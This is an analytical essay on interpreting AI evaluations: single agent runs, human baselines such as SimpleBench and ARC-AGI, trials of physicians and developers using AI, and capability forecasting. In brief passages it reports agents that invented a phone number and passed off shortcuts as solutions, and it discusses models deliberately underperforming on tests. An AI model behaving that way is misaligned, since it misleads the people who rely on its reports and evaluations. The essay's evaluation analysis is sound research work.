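Kapoor and colleagues count two errors. The agent forgot where it had stored its login details for Apple's system, and a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. People stepped in five times, but four of those interventions were due to Apple's rules or faults in the set-up, such as a harness crash. The finished app also has a sound switch that doesn't work, and its page in the store had a badly formatted screenshot. Neither defect prevented publication, which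 was the team's test of success, but a customer might have counted both as errors too.

### What one success can establish

At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. If a team had made ten attempts and published only the one that worked, that lower limit would fall to about 0.5%. Terence Tao has complained that companies announcing proofs leave out their failures, and his complaint applies just as much here. CRUX reduces the problem by publishing its logs and planning a new evaluation every month or two, although someone still chooses the tasks.

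Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't compare models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. They want to find out what an agent can do under favourable conditions, before many people can do the same cheaply. An average over hundreds of tasks is unsuited to that purpose, and at $1,000 a run it would be unaffordable.

The agent's success is enough to show a spam risk for the App Store, even if most attempts would fail. At $25 per submission, a spammer would pay about $500 per published app if only one submission in twenty succeeded, plus the cost of monitoring, and could improve the method with practice. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. The same success would be a poor reason for a company to let an agent publish its apps unsupervised, since that decision depends on how often the agent fails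 and how much damage its failures do.

Even the claim that an agent succeeded once needs a definition of success. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into software a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that it failed on the traditional first exercise for beginners when they followed the standard instructions. The result was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much less impressive as a product. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the argument about it arose because nobody had specified in advance whether the project was meant to test the agents' ability to do such work or the quality of the product.

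Reading the logs helps, but a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, more than any team can read closely, and programs that search the logs miss things. Reviewers noticed the invented phone number only in a later round. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to monitor the agent's actions as they happen, which would also let people stop a mistake before it reaches someone outside the test.

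A failure in a single run can also mislead. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both agents failed and tried to pass off shortcuts as solutions. With guidance from people, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step computations that had not appeared in training. Readers need both results to see that Claude Code could do the task and how much it depended on help.

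## Human baselines and trials with users

A claim that a model performs "above human level" compares a model's score with a human score, and developers usually describe how they measured the model's score more carefully. Readers can conclude little from a human score without knowing who took the test, how many people took it, what they were paid, and how much time and help they had. Even a sound comparison only measures the model against people working without it. Finding out whether people do better work with the model requires a trial with users.

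### Nine people and a score of 83.7%

SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Its makers wanted a test on which ordinary people would beat the best models. They put the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, at 83.7%. An early version of the site, *Simple Bench*, claimed that English speakers "can score 90%+".

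For a long time, every model scored below the human baseline on SimpleBench. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4% when it led the models, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. The benchmark's makers have since struck out the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's subtitle and the sentence saying that people outperform every model. Tabbit (2026), a secondary site that marks its own figures as unverified, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at about 86%.

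Models appear to have passed people on SimpleBench, but the human score comes from only nine participants. According to Tabbit, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 random questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page states that the models answer all 213 questions five times.

Suppose that people's true accuracy on the whole test averages $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from person to person. If $n$ people each answer $m$ random questions, the standard error of their average score is

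$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{nm}}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of people and the second from the choice of questions. Assuming people's true accuracy varies by about 10 points, nine people answering 25 questions each give a standard error of 4.1 points. The 95% range then runs from about 74% to 93%, with the usual adjustment for such a small group.

Every model score mentioned above lies inside that range, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview may already have matched the average person of this kind, and Fable 5.1 may still be behind. Giving the same nine people all the questions wouldn't help much, because the first term would still leave a margin of nearly 8 points. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 65 people answering 25 questions each. Even then, the result would apply only to people like them, and a group with less schooling or weaker English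 might score much lower.

### How test conditions change the human score

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how 101 benchmarks of questions about pictures reported human performance. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit for its participants, and one stated the screen resolution.

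Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They had 153 people answer questions about 960 pictures, with the answer options reduced to two per question in the main study. People saw a picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. Online participants scored 66.9% when they glimpsed the picture before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

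The 14-point difference probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary benchmarks, because an 80-millisecond glimpse is an unusually harsh test. But people who could look for as long as they liked still scored about 5 points lower if they did not know the question in advance. A benchmark builder could easily choose when to show people the question and not report it.

People did worst on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% in the best condition, where guessing would get 50%. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. A higher score from a model would mostly reflect better access to the details in the picture. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people the question first and unlimited viewing time, and either allowing zoom or labelling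 the score as limited by the display.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why. With these details, readers can see when a "human level" score is based on only nine people, though reporting them doesn't make the baseline good.

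### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have had some of the most extensive human testing in the field. François Chollet designed the first one in 2019 to test how well a person or machine solves unfamiliar puzzles without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

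Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in person for the second version, *ARC-AGI-2*. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts across all the candidate tasks. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries.

The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists the "human panel" at 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each task. No individual is known to have scored 100%. The figure resembles pass@k, with several people in place of several attempts, but the leaderboard lists it alongside the scores of single models. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates what an average tester would score. On the 120 tasks used to rank models, nine or ten people usually tried each task and about 4.8 solved it on average,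 which gives 53% or less. GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% was therefore close to the estimate for an average tester, although it was 47 points below the human panel's score on the leaderboard.

The rule for choosing tasks also lets in some that most people can't do. If only one person in nine could solve a task, two or more of nine testers would still have a 26% chance of solving it. However, the payment scheme may have lowered human scores. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per success, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks than by working on them.

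The third version replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part, and each game was completed by at least two of them. In the 25 public games, 42% of attempts succeeded (145 of 342). All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. The private games, which count for the official ranking, are harder.

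*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, explains how it turns these attempts into a baseline. If a model takes $a$ actions to complete a level and the human baseline is $h$ actions, the level score is basically

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one who doesn't finish scores zero. The baseline $h$ is the median among people who completed the level, so people who failed don't affect it. In one public game only two of 12 players finished, which means that the baseline for the final level comes from one of those two. A person picked at random from the street would score far below the 100% that stands for human performance.

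The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median in April 2026 because a lucky early choice could decide the best results. The scoring changes raised scores by only about half a point.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon above 97%.

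Both harnesses let the model carry notes from move to move, and the main difference is that the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. R&D World reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. This supports a claim of "above human level" much more strongly than SimpleBench does, because the lead is large and the model beat people who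 had succeeded.

The comparison counts moves but not the money spent on each attempt. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while a paid human attempt cost perhaps $20. The model's reasoning may also differ from a person's. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency, since two players can take similar actions for different reasons.

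### When people work with the model

Most professionals who use a reasoning model decide for themselves what to do with its answer. A randomised trial can measure whether the model helps them. Researchers randomly assign people to complete tasks with or without the model, then score their work. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in skill or in the work they do.

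Three scores are useful here. People working alone score $H$, people with the model score $J$ (for joint), and the model alone scores $M$. A benchmark measures only $M$. The benefit to users is $J-H$, and it can be small even when $M$ is very high. Users may leave out a fact that the model needs, or reject its correct answer in favour of their own wrong one. They may also catch its mistakes, in which case $J$ can be higher than either of the other scores. When the model is better than the people, the share of its lead that they capture is

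$$u=\frac{J-H}{M-H}.$$

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a table of recent studies of physicians. Three of them give all three scores. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without GPT-4. In a companion trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients. McDuff and colleagues (2025) had 20 physicians list possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases, with help from a specially trained version of Google's PaLM 2. The last column below is calculated from the other three, which come from the comment.

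| Study | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of AI's lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Difficult cases, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

In the diagnostic trial, the model did much better than the physicians, but physicians who used it scored only two points higher than those who didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. The management trial also used GPT-4, but there the model's help closed 91% of the gap between the physicians' score and its own. This may be because a physician can easily add a forgotten test or precaution to a management plan, while accepting a different diagnosis means giving up one's own. The 91% is rather uncertain because the gap was only 8 points. If the physicians' score with the model had been 3 points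 lower, the share would have been about 54%.

Physicians with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the three studies. But the models worked from tidy written cases, for which somebody had already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which facts to include, so these results don't show that hospitals should leave physicians out.

Other studies in the same table let the model question the patient itself. Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in text conversations with either a physician or a Google model. The model's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the physicians. Liévin and colleagues (2026) extended the method to care over several visits. Reviewers judged 95% of the model's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'. The studies are good evidence that a model can gather information for itself, but the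 physicians had to work through a text chat that they weren't used to, which probably favoured the model.

### A reasoning model against physicians

The largest reported lead by a model over physicians comes from Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Science*, which tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in six experiments. On a set of management cases, the model scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap mostly reflects how the answers were marked.

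The marking scheme works largely as a checklist. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items, and graders deduct nothing for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. A physician who names the three most useful tests will score less than a model that lists everything. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Its plan earned one of two possible points, for being "helpful".

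The physicians' 34% also came from the earlier management trial, which used different graders. Brodeur and colleagues took the physicians' results from past publications in five of the six experiments. Differences between the graders or between the groups of physicians could have widened the gap.

The criticism is persuasive about the size of the gap, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 alone scored only 43.7% in the trial that supplied the physicians' figures. If the checklist mainly rewarded long answers, GPT-4 should have done well too, because it also tends to write at length. Either o1's answers were much longer than GPT-4's, or o1 was much better at managing patients. Penalties for harmful or wasteful tests would help to show which is true.

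The sixth experiment compared o1 with two senior physicians on 76 real emergency patients. With only the first nurse's notes, o1 put the right diagnosis first for 67.1% of patients, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By the time of admission to hospital, when test results were available, o1 scored 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%. Its lead over the better physician had shrunk from nine patients to two. Allenlimd takes this as a sign that the model's advantage lies in listing possibilities when little is known. But scores get closer together when the evidence makes most diagnoses clear, so the smaller lead is weak evidence about how the model reasons. Two physicians are also a very small sample of the profession.

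### Members of the public and health workers

Patients have less medical knowledge than physicians, so they could gain more from a good model. They may also find it harder to ask the right question and judge the reply. In a large randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), members of the public used a language model to work out what condition a patient might have and what kind of care to seek.

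Given the full case, the model alone identified the condition 95% of the time. People who used the model identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without it. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the trial's data in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* to identify the sources of the 61-point gap.

| Test | Correct condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
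| Model answers a complete case written by doctors | 95% | |
| Model answers a single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| Model answers after a back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Person names the condition after using the model | 34% | 30 points |

A benchmark that used real people's messages and whole conversations could capture the first two losses, but not the last, which depends on what people do with the answer. Raman and colleagues note that the split between the first two losses would change if they took the steps in a different order. The last 30 points are what remained, so they could include people who ignored the right answer as well as people who couldn't pick it out from several suggestions.

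The model was much worse at choosing the right level of care, such as staying at home or going to hospital. It was right in 56% of cases on its own, and people using it were right in 44%. This choice can matter more to a patient than naming the condition, and a report that gave only the 95% score would have left out this weakness.

Raman and colleagues also describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues (2026) with health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders after consulting a model, and they liked the notes it helped them write. But patients who needed tests were no more likely to get them, so surveying only the workers would have made the model look successful.

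### Developers who felt faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap between programmers' opinions and their results. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on software projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from their own lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The developers took 19% longer when they used AI (95% range, 2% to 39% longer). They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised METR researchers Joel Becker and Nate Rush.

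Some tasks take ten times as long as others, so a plain comparison of hours would be very noisy. The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* explains how METR seems to deal with this. Before the random draw, developers estimate how long each task would take without AI. METR then fits

$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta\log E_i+\delta A_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the actual time for task $i$, $E_i$ is the estimate, $A_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. AI changes the time by a factor of $e^{\delta}$, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.17.

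METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include a slowdown, and METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

The main problem was that developers increasingly refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. It is also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer runs several AI agents at once.

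Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. By METR's method, the average saving is 29%. If the developer withholds from the trial four in five of the tasks on which AI would help, the average saving falls to 11%. The trial is still fair for the tasks it includes, but those are no longer typical of the developer's work.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The first result still stands for the developers, projects and tools studied, but people who cite it as the effect of AI on programming today are generalizing much too far.

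### Old models and unpractised users

Trials take so long that the model is often obsolete by the time the results appear. The Nature Medicine comment lists eight studies from 2024 to 2026, and only two tested a reasoning model, in both cases a version of o1. The three that report how physicians did with AI used GPT-4 or PaLM 2, so they provide no direct evidence about how physicians work with a reasoning model. Brodeur and colleagues started their runs with o1 in September 2024, before the management trial of GPT-4 was published, and their own paper appeared in 2026.

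A newer model will sometimes fix the problems an old trial found, especially if the old model was giving wrong answers. But in the trial with the public, the model already identified 95% of conditions from complete cases, so a newer model could gain at most 5 percentage points on that test. It would have to help people in other ways, for example by asking about missing symptoms and stating its conclusion more plainly. The model's own score may be useless within a year, but the finding that people lose half of its correct suggestions could hold for longer.

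A poor result may also come from the interface or from lack of practice. A physician who has used a chatbot for an hour may get less out of it than one who has used it every day for a year, and a patient may miss key advice in the middle of a long reply. Researchers can test these explanations by training some participants first, or by giving different groups the same model in different interfaces. If scores rise, lack of training or the original interface was lowering them. The untrained result still matters to a hospital that plans to give its staff access without training.

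### Scoring person and model together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want evaluators to regularly test how well people and models work together, which they call "centaur" evaluation. Many people solve a writing or coding task with different models, and evaluators compare the results. A model scores well if people produce good work with it, regardless of how well it does alone.

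Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that such tests would measure helpfulness directly and encourage developers to build models that support people rather than replace them. These tests could well rank models differently from an ordinary leaderboard. Suppose one model scores 92% alone but its users score 76%, while another scores 85% alone and its users score 82% because it explains its reasons clearly. A benchmark would rank the first model higher, but a clinic whose doctors make the final decision would want the second.

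The expense of user trials is a serious obstacle. If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 15 points, a test needs about 140 people per model to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Ranking ten models would take about 1,400 people, and they would need to be replaced or retrained for each new release. Fewer people are needed if each uses several models, but practice with one model may affect how well they use the next.

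Joint scores also depend on who takes part, so they have the same problems as human baselines. A model that helps beginners may slow experts down. The agent's own score is the relevant score for work that a company intends to hand over completely, such as some of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Centaur evaluation would avoid METR's worst difficulty, since nobody would have to work without AI. Developers who refused to join the second experiment might agree to try two coding models on alternate tasks. METR could then learn which model made them faster, but without an unaided group it couldn't tell whether either model saved time.

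## What test results say about future capabilities

Developers have usually released a stronger model by the time a trial's results appear, so readers often use a score to judge what comes next. They tend to confuse what the tested model could do if somebody tried harder with what the next model will do, and with how much will change once millions of people use such models. If a model fails a hacking test, a company might conclude that the model can't hack, that its successor probably won't be able to, or that banks have time to prepare, but each conclusion needs different evidence.

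### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model's success on a task is evidence that it can do that task, provided it had not seen the answer and was graded correctly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on the model's ability. Test results predict performance on similar tasks fairly well. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test should answer about 60% of other questions from the same pool. The score is a less reliable guide to how the model would perform in real attacks, which aren't drawn from that pool.

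A model's failure on a test does not set an upper limit on what it can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a better harness, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

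Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current methods can't establish upper bounds at all, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model. That is right if a bound has to be certain. But a failure can still be good evidence if the evaluators tried hard enough. Let $q$ be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and $e$ the chance that the evaluators would bring it out if it were there. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

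$$\frac{q(1-e)}{1-qe}.$$

If the chance starts at 50%, a weak test with $e=30\%$ lowers it only to 41%, while a thorough one with $e=95\%$ lowers it to 5%. But nobody can observe $e$. Evaluators could estimate it by checking how often later teams got an ability out of a model after the first team had failed, but a new kind of harness would make the estimate obsolete. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because a hundred failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3% only for that harness and budget.

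Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Evaluators can probably outdo an amateur, because they can work with a version that has had no safety training or train it further on the dangerous task. They may not outdo a government, and if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, attackers have the same tools and more time. A model's failure on a test can therefore support a claim such as "an amateur is unlikely to manage this with this model", which is often what a developer needs to know before a release. It is much weaker evidence about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that the evaluators never found or might deliberately underperform on the test.

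### Warning signs that may not come first

Developers also use a model's test failures to argue that the next model will be safe to train. Early safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly assumed a buffer, meaning that a model would show a weaker, related ability well before the dangerous one. Developers would test often enough to notice the weaker ability and then prepare for the dangerous one.

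This can fail if the gap between the two abilities is shorter than the time between tests. The abilities may also appear together, for example because a better training method improves both. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators make developers state and justify such assumptions, and that development stop if the developers can't.

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can't reliably predict the specific capabilities of future models. Overall progress is somewhat easier to predict, because that requires only a measure that rises steadily enough to extrapolate.

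### Joining many benchmarks into one trend

A single benchmark is a poor measure for this purpose, since scores on it usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while every question is too hard, climb steeply, and flatten near the ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks with a model of the form

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(\alpha(\theta-\beta)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

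Here $\theta$ is the AI model's ability, $\beta$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. The formula is close to the one behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. Software estimates all the values together from a table of scores. The AI models don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks, as long as the sets they took overlap enough to connect them.

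Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 for three benchmarks with difficulties of −3, 0 and 3, and that the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year:

| Year | Ability $\theta$ | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 99% | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | nearly 100% | 95% | 50% |

Someone who watched only the easy test would think progress had stopped, while someone who watched only the hard test would think it was speeding up. The index shows the steady rise in ability. It can also be used to forecast scores. If a model scores 73% on the medium test this year, its successor should score about 27% on the hard test next year. That score would be 50% if ability rose by two units instead of one, so a modest error about the trend can produce a large error about a particular benchmark.

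Scores near either end also say less about ability. With $n$ questions and a score of $p$, the standard error of the estimated ability is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For 100 questions and $\alpha=1$, the standard error of the capability estimate is 0.20 units at a score of 50%, 0.59 at 97% and 0.71 at 2%. Wrong answer keys make the estimates less accurate for the strongest models. If the formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, a perfect model limited to 57% by faulty keys would seem to be only 0.28 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

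Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 (range 151.5 to 158.4) on a published index whose units have no meaning in themselves. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and reasoning models appeared at roughly the time of this change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, for three of four measures, the best fit was one line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep, with a one-off jump between the two lines.

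Using a single index to measure ability means assuming that a model's skills mostly rise together. This is roughly true of current models, but the assumption makes the index better for forecasting average scores than for predicting whether a model will learn a particular skill.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

An index of 154 tells a manager nothing about what a model can do. METR's time horizon tries to fix this by measuring difficulty as the time that a task takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve that we can write as

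$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(b\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. People supply the times. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, METR paid them extra for speed or success and took the geometric mean of the successful people's times. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 50 minutes.

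A model with a 12-hour horizon and $b=0.7$ would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than eight minutes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 12 hours. An employer who wants reliable unsupervised work should care much more about the 99% figure, but it is nearly impossible to measure, because if 2% of the tasks in a test suite were broken, no model would appear to reach 99% on tasks of any length.

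METR's main difficulty is finding tasks that are long enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Measuring human times for long tasks takes a lot of labor. Timing three people on each of 100 week-long tasks would take 300 working weeks, or about six years of one person's work.

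The larger suite changed some estimates a good deal. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over three years, doubling every 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 330.

METR argued in its original 2025 post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that such forecasts are robust because the trend is so steep. If every time horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given task length would move by only about two years, or little more than one at a doubling time of 131 days. This argument holds for an error that affects all models equally, but not if the long tasks are easier or harder than their estimated times suggest, because then the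 slope is wrong.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that, with a fixed slope, each model's overall accuracy is enough to recover the trend, regardless of which tasks the model solved. For tasks longer than a minute, the relation between length and success also looked much weaker than the formula assumes. So the horizon may contain little information beyond an average score. The average score still shows that models have improved, so the objection matters more for the claim that if models solve day-long tasks now, they will solve month-long ones after five more doublings.

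By early 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that, of 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These results give a good lower bound on the model's capabilities, even though its time horizon is hardly measurable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

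In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations that models designed were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

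### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4

The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, all the models together had solved three of its 50 problems, and Epoch AI wrote that some problems might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was rather close to his own.

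These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections affected 38% of the problems. If models had lost the point on every faulty problem, a model that scored 97.6% on the new version would have scored about 60% on the old one. Scores on the old version would then have risen from 5% to about 60%. The early models would also have lost points to faulty problems, so scores on the new version would have risen from about 8% to 97.6%.

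Progress was very large on either version, but about 37 of the published 93 points come from changing versions partway through. A chart that joins the two versions puts the whole effect of the corrections in the middle of 2026, so anyone who extended that part of the line would greatly overestimate future progress.

The same model scored 3% on the open problems of FrontierMath Erdős, which would have been a poor forecast. OpenAI released its hundreds of solutions the next month, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The 97.6% score would have been a better forecast, although it covered only problems with known answers.

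### The forecasters' record

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

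| Forecast | Whose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, more bullish than most | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
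| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| No large effect yet on GDP or employment | Most forecasters, Todd included | Correct so far |

The corrections to FrontierMath don't explain why the 32% forecast was too low, because models had already passed 32% on the uncorrected problems by the end of 2025. The corrections do affect another of Todd's comparisons, in which he counts the 94% score as more than three years ahead of his forecast of 97% for 2030. Faulty problems would probably have kept any model well below 97% on the version of the test that existed when he made that forecast.

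Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low scores because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The formula behind the index supports this comparison. With $\alpha=1$, these rises require gains of 0.71 and 0.81 units of ability, while a rise from 10% to 12% requires only 0.20.

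The misses are less independent than they look in a table, because nearly all the forecasts depended on whether the same acceleration would continue, and it did. If it had faded, the cautious forecasters would have looked right on every row. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. He was right to revise his method, but raising every estimate in response would be a mistake. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

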